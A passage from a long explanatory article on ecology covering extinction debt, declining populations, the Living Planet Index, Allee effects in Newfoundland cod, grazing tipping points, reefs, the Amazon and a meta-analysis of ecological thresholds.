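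Part of this late rise is built into the model. Converting the whole region kills every species, whatever the pattern of clearing, so a curve that starts more slowly must rise faster later. The delay is also measured in hectares converted, not in years. Many clearings spreading at once converted the region sooner, and Takashina and Kusumoto warn that scattered clearing may be the greater danger over time.

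The model's results also depended on when a species counts as extinct. If a species dies out as soon as clearing touches its range, which corresponds to the species-area method, losses are heavy early on and then level off. Reserves covering 5% of the region greatly reduced immediate extinctions, and saved more species when introduced after 20% conversion than after 40%. But if species die out only after losing 90% of their range, reserves that small do little in the long run.

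### A species that is doomed while habitat remains

Why would a species die out when some of its habitat survives? The simplest answer comes from a model in which a landscape consists of many equal patches. Let p be the share of patches that a species occupies and h the share that people have left intact. Populations in occupied patches die out at a rate e, and occupied patches supply colonists to empty ones at a rate c (a different constant from the c in S = cA^z). Then:

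dp/dt = cp(h − p) − ep

The first term is the rate at which the species gains patches, and the second is the rate at which it loses them. They balance when p = h − e/c. If e/c = 0.3, the species occupies 70% of patches in an intact landscape and 20% of the original patches once half of them are gone. At h = 0.3 the share falls to zero, so the species will eventually die out once 70% of its habitat is gone, because the remaining patches are too few for new colonies to replace the ones that die out.

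The species may take a long time to disappear. Suppose a landscape has 1,000 patches, with c = 0.1 and e = 0.03 a year, and people suddenly destroy 750 of them at random. The species occupied 70% of patches before the destruction, so it starts with 175 of the 250 that remain. According to the equation, it still occupies about 45 after a century, when it might look rare but stable, and the last one empties after about 740 years. If people had destroyed 900 patches instead, the species would last about 200 years. Delays are therefore longest just past the threshold, though in reality chance would probably eliminate the last few populations sooner.

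Ecologists also apply the model without habitat loss, setting h to 1. *Predicted Disappearance of Cephalantheropsis obcordata in Luofu Mountain* uses it to predict that an orchid will disappear from a mountain in southern China because its local populations die out faster than new ones form.

*Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (Tilman et al., 1994) extended the idea to many competing species. In the model, weaker competitors survive by reaching empty patches before the strongest competitors, which colonise slowly. The strongest therefore have the highest ratio of local extinction to colonisation (e/c) and are doomed first, even though they may be the most common species in the remaining fragments. Further destruction dooms the others in order, from the best competitor to the worst. Each additional loss causes more extinctions when the habitat is already more fragmented.

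Loehle and Li argued in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt revisited* that Tilman and colleagues had applied this result too widely. In their view, the model described a general fall in reproduction, and repeated disturbance or the shrinking of a whole region needed different calculations. The model also assumes that destruction is scattered at random over the distances that seeds or young animals travel, as when houses are built throughout a wood. If most of a prairie is ploughed but one large block remains, neighbouring patches within the block can still recolonise one another, so the species may survive with much less habitat than the equation requires.

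He and Hubbell's criticism does not apply to this mechanism. They objected to calculating extinction debt as the difference between a species-area forecast and the extinctions observed so far, but the patch model predicts delayed extinctions without using a species-area relationship. An extinction debt can exist even if a species-area forecast overstates it.

### How long the delay lasts

In *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016) combined 385 observations from 43 studies of mammals, birds, reptiles, invertebrates and plants in isolated habitat. In almost every case, extinctions lagged behind the habitat loss. The delay was longer in larger fragments, which hold more individuals of each species. For birds in a 10 km² remnant, the fitted half-life of the extinction debt was 351 years, but the first extinction came in less than ten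 years. Even in a 1,000 km² remnant, they expected the first extinction within 32 years.

The 351-year figure is an extrapolation, since nobody has observed such a forest for that long. Halley and colleagues also did not know how many species many of the fragments had at the start. Where a study gave no figure, they used the combined species list from all its fragments. A small fragment may never have held all those species, which would make its losses look larger and faster than they were.

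Some field studies have found shorter delays. In the Atlantic Forest of south-eastern Brazil, *Time-Lag in Responses of Birds to Atlantic Forest Fragmentation* estimates a lag of about 25 years, with sensitive birds still responding to clearing between 1965 and 1978. Halley and Pimm (2023), in *The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities*, cite studies in which forest fragments of 1 to 100 km² lost half their bird species within decades. They also cite an estimate of about 10,000 years for areas of 10,000 to 100,000 km² cut off by rising seas. Size could explain much of the difference. Fragments may also lose many species quickly and the rest very slowly, a pattern that Halley and colleagues found.

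Some expected extinctions may never happen. *Understory Bird Communities in Amazonian Rainforest Fragments* covers the 25 years after the fragments were isolated and reports that the number of species was unlikely to fall further, so little extinction debt remained. Forest was recovering around these fragments, and birds could return. Estimates for permanently isolated fragments may therefore predict too many extinctions in places where forest grows back.

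The species most prone to long delays tend to be large, rare, long-lived and slow to colonise new places, according to *Multiscale Threats Shape the Occurrence Dynamics of a Threatened Aquatic Salamander*, a 2026 study of an amphibian that may have an extinction debt. *Half-millennium evidence suggests that extinction debts of global vertebrates started in the Second Industrial Revolution* (2022) dates the start of today's vertebrate debts to the decades around 1900. Researchers often infer a debt by checking whether the number of species in a place matches its past habitat better than its present habitat. A better match with the past suggests a debt, but other differences between places could also produce it. Takashina and Kusumoto report that ecologists have not agreed on an adequate way to predict the size of a debt, and that published delays range from a few years to 570 years.

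### A slow decline in numbers

A species can also decline without sudden habitat loss, for instance through pollution or hunting. If a species with a million individuals shrinks by 5% every year, 1,000,000 × 0.95^t remain after t years.

| Year | Individuals left | Decline since the start | Extinctions recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0% | 0 |
| 50 | 76,900 | 92% | 0 |
| 100 | 5,900 | 99.4% | 0 |
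| 200 | 35 | 99.997% | 0 |
| 270 | Fewer than 1 | 100% | 1 |

A population of one million animals that shrinks by 5% a year takes about 270 years to fall to its last individual (t = ln(1,000,000)/−ln(0.95)). The extinction count doesn't change until that animal dies, although more than half the population is gone within 14 years. Extinction would probably come sooner than this, because chance events can wipe out a small population and some species breed less successfully when they are sparse (the Allee effect). The decline may also stop, as the sei whale's did when whaling ended in most of its range.

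Starting numbers make surprisingly little difference to how long a declining species survives. If two species both decline by 5% a year, one that starts with two million individuals outlasts one that starts with a million by only about 13.5 years. A population a thousand times larger lasts about 135 years longer. If many species decline together, the rarest die out first and the rest follow, often in quick succession if they started with similar numbers.

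Halley and Pimm found this pattern in a model of Britain's wild birds. They started with 217 species and 130 million birds, and assumed that every species was shrinking by 15.3% a decade, which they derived from an estimated 29% fall in the total weight of British birds between 1969 and 1988. They made the environment fluctuate from year to year, and counted a species as extinct when it fell below a minimum population. Few species died out at first, but later the rate of extinction rose exponentially. In contrast, their simulated forest fragments, based on 11 patches near Manaus in Brazil, lost many species early and fewer later.

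The British scenario is deliberately simple. Real declines vary widely between species, and some British birds are increasing, so losses would be less synchronised than in the model. But the model shows one way an extinction count could stay low for decades and then accelerate under constant pressure. Halley and Pimm point out that the early extinctions could be too few to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

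A similar delay can hide the effects of a warming climate. Species may spread towards the poles into newly suitable places before their populations die out in places that have become too hot. Their ranges then grow for a time, and surveys make the situation look better than it is.

### What the Living Planet Index measures

Researchers have to count individuals to see a decline before it ends in extinction. The best-known attempt to do this worldwide is the Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London manages with WWF. It tracks populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians, each population being the animals of one species in one monitored place. According to WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026*, these populations declined by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022.

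*A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (Ritchie, 2026) explains that this average does not mean that 73% of animals have disappeared, that 73% of species are declining, or that any particular number of species has died out. Of the 35,803 populations in the index, 50% were declining, 43% were increasing and 7% were stable. The index excludes invertebrates and plants.

The average decline can be so steep because researchers take the geometric mean of the rates of change in each population, which multiplies the changes together instead of adding up the animals. Suppose one population grows from 100 to 200 while another shrinks from 100 to 10. The total rises from 200 to 210, but the geometric mean of a doubling and a 90% fall is √(2 × 0.1), or 0.45, so an index of the two would show a 55% decline.

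An average is a reasonable way to notice that one population is close to disappearing, which the total conceals. It is a poor basis for predicting when extinctions will happen, because it doesn't show which populations are in trouble. The 73% decline is equivalent to about 2.5% a year, but few species may be declining at that rate. In the invented pair, for example, one population is heading for extinction while the other is thriving.

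The reported decline rose from 69% in the 2022 edition to 73% in the 2024 edition and stayed there in 2026, but this does not show that wildlife fell by another four percentage points in two years. Ritchie explains that the whole curve shifts when researchers add data or change which populations they include. For example, the 2022 edition counted non-native species, and later ones did not. The 2026 edition added about 1,000 populations, with an effort to cover Africa better.

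Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, concluded that the index overestimates population decline. The index showed a fall of almost 70%, but other analyses of the same population records had found that increases and decreases roughly cancelled out. They traced the difference to several steps in the calculation that give declines more influence than increases.

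*The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* (2025) defends the index's use of a geometric mean, arguing that it responds at the first sign of change and that falling numbers are an early warning because they come before extinctions. Both are sound reasons for tracking abundance this way, but they do not rebut the charge that particular steps in the calculation bias the index towards declines, since an index can give a useful early warning and still exaggerate the losses.

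WWF also notes that three other measures indicate biodiversity loss: the extinction risk of species on the Red List, the share of original biodiversity that remains, and the rate of documented extinctions. This agreement supports the claim that wildlife is in trouble but provides little evidence about whether the average fall was 73% or much less. The declining half of the monitored populations matters for future extinctions whatever the average is.

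### Rarity as a signal

In *Rarity in mass extinctions and the future of ecosystems* (2015), Hull, Darroch and Erwin proposed judging the present crisis by how many once-abundant species have become rare, a condition they called mass rarity. They thought it might be a more reliable basis for comparison with past mass extinctions than extinction rates, which researchers have to extrapolate. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why we might not know*, Pincelli Hull, the palaeontologist who led the work, doubted that anyone understood mass extinctions well enough to identify one from today's rates. Yale Scientific's *Is time running out* (2016) reports that the team also questioned whether present changes amount to a sixth mass extinction, though Simon Darroch thought the rapid decline of marine species such as clams and corals was worrying.

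A species can become too rare to play its role in an ecosystem long before it dies out, as when too few bees remain to pollinate an orchard. Hull and her colleagues call such species ecological ghosts and say the modern ocean is full of them. In their reading of the fossil record, the rarity of once-abundant organisms is the only factor linked with certainty to the widespread ecological change at past extinctions.

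Very rare species seldom leave fossils, so a species that became scarce can look extinct in the fossil record, and palaeontologists have trouble separating the effects of rarity from those of extinction. Darroch notes that ecosystems can collapse over 100 to 10,000 years, a span that fossils typically do not capture, so nobody knows what an ecosystem halfway through such a collapse looks like.

Mass rarity also has no agreed threshold like the 75% species loss that usually defines a mass extinction. Researchers would have to decide how scarce a species must be to count as rare, and compare its abundance with an earlier level that they often do not know. For most insects and other invertebrates, they have too few population counts to do this. However, rarity appears long before extinction, when people may still be able to restore the species.

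## Thresholds and tipping points in populations and ecosystems

A rare species is harder to restore when rarity itself slows its population growth. Some animals struggle to find mates or fend off predators when there are few of them, and some plants set little seed when few of their neighbours are in flower. This is the Allee effect, named after the American zoologist Warder Allee, who showed in the 1930s that goldfish survive better when more of them share a tank. If the effect is strong enough, a population has a threshold below which it dies out, even after whatever made it rare has stopped. Pastures, lakes, reefs and forests may have thresholds for related reasons.

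### A critical population size

The textbook equation for a population of N individuals, in a place that can support K of them, is:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here r is the yearly growth rate of a population too small to be crowded. Growth per individual is highest when N is smallest, so the population recovers from any low point. One more factor adds an Allee effect:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1)

A is the critical population size. Below it, the last factor is negative and the population declines to extinction. Suppose r is 0.1 a year, K is 1,000 and A is 100. A population of 110 grows by about 0.9% a year, while one of 90 shrinks by about 0.9% and one of 50 by nearly 5%. The percentage growth rate is highest, at about 20% a year, when there are 550 animals.

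Suppose hunters kill a fixed share of the animals each year. If they kill 10%, the population settles at 870, and if they kill 20%, it settles at 600. The population cannot replace losses of more than about 20.25% a year, so hunting at 21% wipes it out. Extending the trend between 10% and 20% would wrongly predict that several hundred animals survive hunting at 25%.

Hunting also raises the critical size, from 100 animals with no hunting to 230 at 10% and 500 at 20%. A hard winter that killed a fifth of the animals would do no lasting harm to an unhunted population of 1,000. The same winter would cut the 600 animals under 20% hunting to 480, below the critical size, and they would die out if the hunting continued.

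Many Allee effects are weak, meaning that growth slows at low numbers but stays positive, so the population has no critical size but recovers slowly. Telling a weak effect from a strong one requires data from very small populations.

### The extinction vortex

Small populations face other dangers that reinforce one another, a process the biologists Michael Gilpin and Michael Soulé named the "extinction vortex" in 1986. Four animals have a one in eight chance of all being the same sex, compared with about one in 500 for ten animals. In a small group, relatives end up mating, and if their inbred young survive less well, the group shrinks further and the next generation is more inbred still. Even a small population that grows on average can disappear after a run of bad years, as *Stochastic extinction* explains.

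In *Quantifying the extinction vortex*, Fagan and Holmes (2006) looked for this pattern in ten wild vertebrate populations, including African wild dogs, whooping cranes and wood turtles, that had each been counted for at least 12 years until they died out. A population's remaining time was roughly proportional to the logarithm of its size, as it would be if numbers fell by a fixed percentage every year. But the yearly declines became steeper and more erratic towards the end. Populations in their last decade also had less time left than populations of the same size had at earlier stages. Four of the ten never increased again after dropping below 50 animals.

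Williams, McRae and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the extinction vortex*, repeated the analysis with 35 populations from 32 species (25 birds, five mammals and two reptiles) and found the same acceleration, which was stronger in small-bodied species.

Both studies included only populations that went extinct, so they cannot show how often a small population enters a vortex. This selection may also explain some of the acceleration, because a randomly fluctuating population that reaches zero must have had an unusually bad last few years, even without feedback. The genetic part of the vortex rests more on theory. In the model of *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue*, a population in a changed environment loses genetic diversity as it shrinks, which slows its adaptation and makes it shrink further.

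### Cod off Newfoundland

The northern cod of Newfoundland and Labrador are a well-known example of a population that collapsed and was slow to recover. Factory trawlers arrived from Europe in the 1960s, and the catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, about three times the yearly average of the 1950s, according to Sustainable Fisheries UW. By 1978 the catch had fallen to 138,500 tonnes. The stock recovered briefly in the 1980s and then crashed. In July 1992 Canada closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work.

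Kuparinen and Hutchings (2014), in *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect*, cite an estimate that one Atlantic cod population had fallen by 99% since 1962. This decline did not add to the extinction count, because the species lives on both sides of the Atlantic.

The cod stayed scarce through the 1990s even after overfishing stopped, which suggests that overfishing was not the only problem. Most of the later growth came between 2010 and 2016. Causes other than fishing had killed less than a third of the older cod each year, but around 1992 to 1994 they killed about 92% a year, judging by the mortality rates in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). The water had been extremely cold, and capelin, a small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991.

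An Allee effect could explain the slow recovery if predators take a larger share of a small population. Kuparinen and Hutchings tested this in a simulation of northern cod. They fished the simulated population down to 5% of its natural level, stopped fishing, and raised adult natural mortality whenever the population was below 20% of its natural level. If mortality rose by 50%, the cod recovered about as fast as they did with no increase. If it rose by 75%, recovery took far longer, and if it doubled, the cod had reached only 10 to 15% of their natural level after a century.

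Seals may have caused the extra deaths, since harp seals had increased fourfold in eastern Canada and grey seals fiftyfold. But the extra deaths were an input to the simulation, so it can show that they would stall a recovery but not whether seals or low numbers caused them.

Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022), in *Allee effects and the Allee-effect zone in northwest Atlantic cod*, found more direct evidence in a different stock, the cod of St Pierre Bank off Newfoundland's south coast. They compared the total weight of spawning adults with the number of young for each year from 1959 to 2017. They fitted two standard models, in which each adult produces more surviving young as adults become scarcer, and two that allow the opposite, an Allee effect. The Allee-effect models fitted much better and put the threshold at about 86,000 to 90,000 tonnes of spawners, a little under half the highest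 level on record.

That threshold is the point where the curve of young fish against spawners changes from bending upwards to bending downwards. A stock below it can still grow if enough young survive, so it is not a critical size like A.

Until the mid-1970s, all four models fit the St Pierre Bank data almost equally well. Their fits diverged only when spawners became scarce, and the estimated probability of an Allee effect then rose above 90%. A manager in 1970 could not have used the stock's own record to predict how it would behave at low numbers.

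Production of young might also have fallen because the sea changed while the cod were scarce. Winter et al. (2023), in *Spawner weight and ocean temperature drive Allee effect dynamics*, link the Allee effect to the size of spawning fish and water temperature, which would mean that the threshold can move. Fishing also complicates the explanation, because Canada closed the St Pierre Bank fishery for only three years, from 1994 to 1996, and catches then quickly returned to 1980s levels.

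Most fish stocks behave more as the standard models assume. Keith, Bowlby and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics and recovery potential of exploited marine teleosts*, studied 77 stocks and found that growth generally rose as numbers fell. In 75 of them, growth without fishing was lowest when the stock was largest. The two exceptions were cod stocks in the northwest Atlantic, one of them Newfoundland's. Without fishing, the Newfoundland stock would have shrunk by about 11% a year at 40% of its peak size but grown by about 7% a year at its smallest.

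This does not look like a population trapped below a critical size. However, part of the pattern follows from the method, because a stock must have grown after its lowest recorded size, or that size would not have been the lowest.

The two Newfoundland stocks have since diverged. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that northern cod had 542,000 tonnes of spawners at the start of 2026, up from 338,000 two years earlier. It estimates that deaths from fishing have stayed below 5% a year since 2004, and it links most natural deaths since 2010 to the supply of capelin. Food supply therefore explains the slow recovery of northern cod better than a fixed critical population size does, though an Allee effect may still have delayed it.

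Since 2000, the cod spawning stock on St Pierre Bank has been in what Fisheries and Oceans Canada calls the Critical Zone. *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026) reports preliminary figures near the record low and no sign of recovery, so an Allee effect remains plausible.

Northern cod now have a 70% likelihood of being in the department's "Healthy Zone". Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* argues that the new status comes largely from changed benchmarks. The department also warns that its revisions have improved the stock's apparent status more than the change in biomass supports. It first estimated the biomass at the start of 2025 at about 524,000 tonnes, then lowered the estimate to 449,000 a year later. Jake Rice, formerly the department's chief scientist, says the old stock exceeded 1.1 million tonnes and that the present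 ocean could not support a stock that large.

### A pasture with two stable states

An ecosystem can also have a threshold when no species in it has an Allee effect of its own. Ecologists often explain this with a model of grazing. Noy-Meir (1975), in *Stability of grazing systems*, had analysed when a herd and its pasture are stable together, and May (1977), in *Thresholds and breakpoints in ecosystems with a multiplicity of stable states*, used an equation of this form:

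dV/dt = rV(1 − V/K) − cV²/(V² + 1)

V is the amount of vegetation. The first term is ordinary plant growth, with rate r and a maximum of K, and the second is what the animals eat. The herd finds little to eat when plants are very sparse. Once plants are plentiful, it eats about c no matter how much grows, because each animal can eat only so much. The units are arbitrary, and here r = 1 and K = 10.

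Vegetation stops changing when growth equals grazing. The levels at which this happens depend on c, the grazing pressure:

| Grazing pressure (c) | Stable, well covered | Unstable balance point | Stable, nearly bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | None | None |
| 1.5 | 8.2 | None | None |
| 2.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 0.68 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.46 |
| 2.7 | None | None | 0.42 |

In the model, vegetation falls gently from about 8.9 to 7.3 as c rises from 1 to 2. A straight line through those two points gives about 6.2 at c = 2.7. But the well-covered state disappears at c ≈ 2.60, where vegetation falls from about 4.8 to 0.4.

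The collapse comes from a feedback in which the herd eats a larger share of the vegetation as it thins. At c = 2, the herd eats about 27% of the standing vegetation per unit of time when V is 7.3, but 47% when V is 4 and 80% when V is 2. Thinner vegetation also grows faster, because the plants have more room, and this growth makes up the loss on a lightly grazed pasture. Past the tipping point, growth can no longer keep up, and each loss of vegetation leads to heavier grazing on what remains. The decline ends only when the plants are so sparse that the animals find few of them.

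For values of c between about 1.79 and 2.60, the pasture has two stable states, and its history determines which one it is in. The balance point in the table separates them, much as the critical size A separates growth from extinction. At c = 2, a drought would have to cut vegetation from 7.3 to below 2.0 to push the pasture into the bare state. At c = 2.5, a fall from 5.8 to below 3.7 would be enough. Moderate overgrazing may therefore do little visible harm while making the pasture more vulnerable to drought.

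Recovery requires more than undoing the last increase in grazing. If the farmer cuts c from 2.7 to 2.5, a bare pasture stays bare, with vegetation of about 0.46, and it is still bare at c = 2. Vegetation climbs from about 1.1 to 7.7 only when c drops below about 1.79, roughly 31% under the level that caused the collapse. This gap between the collapse point and the recovery point is called hysteresis.

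The collapse can be hard to notice at first. Suppose time is in years and a farmer raises c from 2.5 to 2.7 on a pasture with vegetation of 5.8. Vegetation takes about 14 years to fall to 4.2, a loss of roughly 0.1 a year that looks like a continuing gentle decline, but only about ten more years to fall to 1. The pasture recovers if the farmer returns c to 2.5 within about 18 years, while vegetation is still above 3.7, but not if the farmer waits longer.

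The same feedback does not always produce a tipping point. With K = 5, as on poorer land, the equation has one stable state for every c. Vegetation still halves, from 2.5 to about 1.2, as c rises from 1.45 to 1.55, but it returns along the same path when grazing eases. This pasture therefore has a steep threshold but no hysteresis. The two pastures would be hard to tell apart from a survey of the decline alone.

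The model also keeps the herd at a constant size, although real animals would starve or farmers would move them when food ran short, and it treats the pasture as uniform. Other mechanisms can have the same effect, and Rietkerk and Van de Koppel (1997) proposed that soil is responsible in dry grasslands. Where water or nutrients limit growth, sparse plants may grow too slowly to replace what the animals eat. Bare ground soaks up less rain and loses soil, so removing the herd may not be enough for the plants to recover.

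In *Bistability Dynamics in Structured Ecological Models*, Jiang and Shi list the spread of the Sahara, the loss of Caribbean coral and the clouding of shallow lakes as examples of abrupt shifts under gradual change. A shift alone does not prove that two stable states exist under the same conditions, since the conditions may have changed permanently. Nor do these examples show how often thresholds appear in field data.

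### Turning over a lake's food web

Experiments help because researchers know which pressure changed and when. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which researchers added predators to one lake and left a neighbouring lake alone. The first lake initially held only 39 adult largemouth bass and was full of small fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. Bass already dominated the second lake. Both lakes had the same weather, so an outside event was unlikely to explain a difference between them.

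The team added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in two batches in the summer of 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,281 young bass. The young ate plankton at first and other fish as they grew. The small fish crowded together, probably for safety, and their numbers fell. Larger zooplankton became more common, and the amount of algae rose and fell. By about August 2010, the lake's small fish, zooplankton and algae resembled those of the neighbouring lake.

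The 42 added fish could hardly have caused this change alone. Their offspring caused much of it, which is why adding so few fish had such a large effect. Statistical tests detected non-linear changes in the altered lake but not in the other, and some indicators of instability appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

The experiment shows that gradually adding bass to a lake can reorganise its whole food web within three summers. It provides no evidence of hysteresis, because the team did not remove the added bass to see whether the small fish came back. Carpenter and colleagues also say they do not know the exact mechanism. They tested only one lake, where they controlled the pressure and sampled constantly, so a similar shift elsewhere might be harder to recognise.

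### Warm-water coral reefs

Reef-building corals depend on algae that live in their tissue and feed them. If the water stays about 1 °C above its usual summer maximum for several weeks, the corals expel the algae and turn white. They may recover if the water cools soon, but otherwise may starve. The International Coral Reef Initiative, a partnership of governments and organisations, said in April 2025 that 84% of the world's reef area had experienced heat this severe since the start of 2023.

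The 2025 Global Tipping Points report concluded that warm-water reefs, on which hundreds of millions of people depend for their livelihoods, are already crossing their thermal tipping point at 1.4 °C of global warming. It describes the current dieback as unprecedented and argues that preventing permanent loss would require bringing warming back below 1.5 °C and towards 1 °C. Reducing overfishing and nutrient pollution could make reefs more resilient in the meantime.

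Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, told the Guardian when the report appeared that he accepted reefs were in decline, but he pointed to emerging evidence that corals can adapt and that some reefs could remain viable at 2 °C. He also worried that people might give up on reefs they thought were past saving. The disagreement is partly about scale. Some reefs in cooler or well-mixed water could survive even if most do not, and a single global temperature may not show that difference.

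It also matters whether the reefs' threshold involves a feedback, because repeated heat can produce a threshold without one. If each severe heatwave kills half the coral on a reef and coral cover grows back by 7% a year, the reef needs about ten years to recover. It stays healthy if heatwaves come every 12 years, but if they come every five, it has only about 17% of its coral left after 25 years. A small change in the climate could move the reef from one case to the other. If heatwaves became rare again, the remaining coral would regrow.

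A feedback makes recovery harder. Seaweed can cover dead coral and stop young corals from settling, and as the reef's structure crumbles, it may shelter fewer of the fish that eat seaweed. Caribbean reefs are the usual example, but a disease also killed most of their seaweed-eating sea urchins in the 1980s, and fishing continued. These lasting pressures could have kept the reefs overgrown even if they had only one stable state. The evidence that heat is killing corals on a vast scale is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the dead reefs could not regrow in cooler water.

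### The Amazon forest

Forest loss in the Amazon may cause further loss by reducing rainfall. Trees draw water from the soil and release it through their leaves as vapour. Winds carry the vapour west, and some of it falls again as rain on forest further inland. Clearing or killing trees therefore dries the forest downwind, where drought and fire may kill more trees. Grasses that grow in the gaps burn easily and make the next fire more likely.

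This feedback increases the damage but does not necessarily make it unstoppable. Suppose that each 100 km² of lost forest dries the land downwind enough to kill another 30 km². Losing those 30 km² then kills nine more, and so on, for a total of about 143 km². If each 100 km² kills another 90, the total is 1,000 km². The tipping point comes when the additional loss per 100 km² reaches 100 km², because the loss then continues without levelling off, even if clearing stops. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones precisely enough to say how close the Amazon is to a tipping point.

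Flores, Montoya and colleagues (2024), in *Critical transitions in the Amazon forest system*, combined maps of drought, fire, deforestation and other disturbances. They estimated that 10 to 47% of the forest will be exposed to several of these at once by 2050, which could trigger a shift to another type of vegetation. Some of the exposed forest would survive.

Forest appears stable where more than about 1,800 mm of rain falls a year and becomes rare below about 1,000 mm. In between, either forest or more open vegetation can persist, just as a grazed pasture can have two possible states over a range of conditions. Much of the evidence comes from comparing tree cover in different places, which may also differ in soil and fire history, so it doesn't show that any one place could switch between forest and open vegetation.

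The global warming threshold is even less certain. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) estimates it at about 3.5 °C, with a range of 2 to 6 °C. According to the 2025 Global Tipping Points report, warming and deforestation together could cause widespread dieback below 2 °C. The estimates differ partly because deforestation lowers the warming that the forest can withstand.

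Franco, Rizzo and colleagues (2025), in *How climate change and deforestation interact in the transformation of the Amazon rainforest*, estimated that deforestation caused about three quarters of the fall in dry-season rainfall in the Brazilian Amazon from 1985 to 2020. They also found that the local climate changed most during the first 10 to 40% of clearing, so extending the early trend would overestimate later change. This does not rule out a tipping point for the trees, since a forest may tolerate drying for years before it starts to die.

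### Many species reaching their limits together

Losses can come suddenly even without a feedback if many species have similar limits. For example, a bay might have 100 species in water that reaches 29 °C in summer and warms by 0.03 °C a year. If the species' upper limits all lie between 30.0 and 30.4 °C, none passes its limit for 33 years, and all 100 do in the next 13. If their limits were spread evenly over 4 °C instead, the same rate of warming would take about 133 years to affect them all.

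Trisos, Merow and Pigot (2020), in *The projected timing of abrupt ecological disruption from climate change*, used the ranges of more than 30,000 land and sea species to test whether species in the same place would pass their climate limits at about the same time. They set each species' limit at the most extreme climate it had experienced anywhere in its range, then used climate models to project when each place would exceed the limits of the species living there. In most places, the species that passed their limits did so almost simultaneously. With high greenhouse gas emissions, these abrupt events would begin in tropical oceans before 2030 and reach tropical forests by 2050.

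Many tropical species already live in some of the hottest places on Earth, so the highest temperatures at which they have been recorded are close together, near the top of the present climate range. Warming pushes these species together into conditions that none of them has experienced.

If warming stays below 2 °C, fewer than 2% of local communities would see more than a fifth of their species exposed abruptly, compared with about 15% at 4 °C.

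These projections may overstate the losses, because species can often survive hotter conditions than they have met in the wild. Some could also adapt or move to cooler places. But the method leaves out food webs, so it misses species that die out because their prey or pollinators have gone. Unlike the bare pasture, a bay whose species have only passed their heat limits does not need to cool below those limits to recover. Species that survived elsewhere could then return, but any that had died out everywhere would be lost.

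## How common ecological thresholds are

The overgrazed pasture, the bleached reef and the lake stocked with bass show how an ecosystem could change suddenly. Ecologists return to such cases because they are dramatic, which makes them a poor guide to how most ecosystems behave. A fair estimate of how common thresholds are requires ecosystems chosen for other reasons and some agreement about what a threshold is.

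### What counts as evidence

Researchers define "tipping point" in different ways. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) starts with a generic definition, a state in which a small change in conditions can lead to a large change in the system. It notes that researchers often also require the change to be abrupt or irreversible, and that several different mathematical structures can produce it. *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?* (Brook, Ellis and colleagues, 2013) applies the term to any sharp steepening of the response to a pressure, even one that reverses when the pressure eases.

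The least demanding evidence for a threshold is a break in the response. As pressure rises evenly, the ecosystem changes far more over one short stretch than on either side of it. A break is enough to make a straight-line forecast wrong, but it doesn't show that feedbacks are involved.

It is harder to show that an ecosystem can settle into either of two states under the same conditions, such as clear or cloudy water in a shallow lake. Researchers have to hold conditions steady, disturb the ecosystem briefly and see whether it stays changed. More often, as in the Amazon, they can only compare places that may differ in other ways.

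The third kind of evidence is failure to recover after the pressure has gone. This points to hysteresis if researchers wait long enough. Most of the growth in Newfoundland's northern cod stock since Canada closed the fishery in 1992 came after 2010, so a study in 2005 might have wrongly concluded that the stock was stuck at low numbers.

### Hidden thresholds and false ones

Many experiments test only two or three levels of pressure. Suppose researchers warm meadow plots by 2 °C and 4 °C and find that plant growth falls to 95% and 50% of normal. A sudden drop somewhere between the two temperatures fits these results, but so does a smooth curve that passes through 81% at 3 °C. Plots warmed by 3 °C could distinguish the two, because a sudden drop would leave growth near 95% or near 50%. Even that might not help if untreated plots already differ from one another by 20 or 30 percentage points.

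Averaging can hide thresholds completely. Suppose 100 lakes each turn cloudy abruptly, but at different phosphorus levels, spread evenly from 20 to 120 micrograms per litre. Each extra microgram turns one more lake cloudy, so the share of cloudy lakes rises in a straight line although no lake changed gradually.

False thresholds are also easy to find. A line that can bend anywhere always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a break fitted to six noisy points may describe only the noise. A drought or disease that strikes while the pressure is rising can also cause a real collapse at a pressure level that isn't a threshold.

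### A search through 4,601 results

In 2020, Helmut Hillebrand, an ecologist at the University of Oldenburg, and eight colleagues published what is probably the largest search for ecological thresholds. They selected 24 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) from 979 candidate studies and divided them by pressure and response into 36 datasets, which held 4,601 results from field experiments and observations. The pressures included warming, fertiliser, fishing and habitat fragmentation. The responses were mostly processes such as plant growth, feeding and nutrient flow, and the team left out changes in the number of species.

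Each result compares a disturbed site with an undisturbed one. Hillebrand's team took the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two measurements, so that a doubling (+0.69) and a halving (−0.69) count equally. They then ordered the results in each dataset from weakest to strongest pressure and ran three tests.

| What the test looked for | Datasets in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Responses that change with pressure, gradually or abruptly | 23 of 36 |
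| A change in the spread of responses as pressure rises | 8 of 36 |
| Responses that fall into separate clusters | 0 of 36 |

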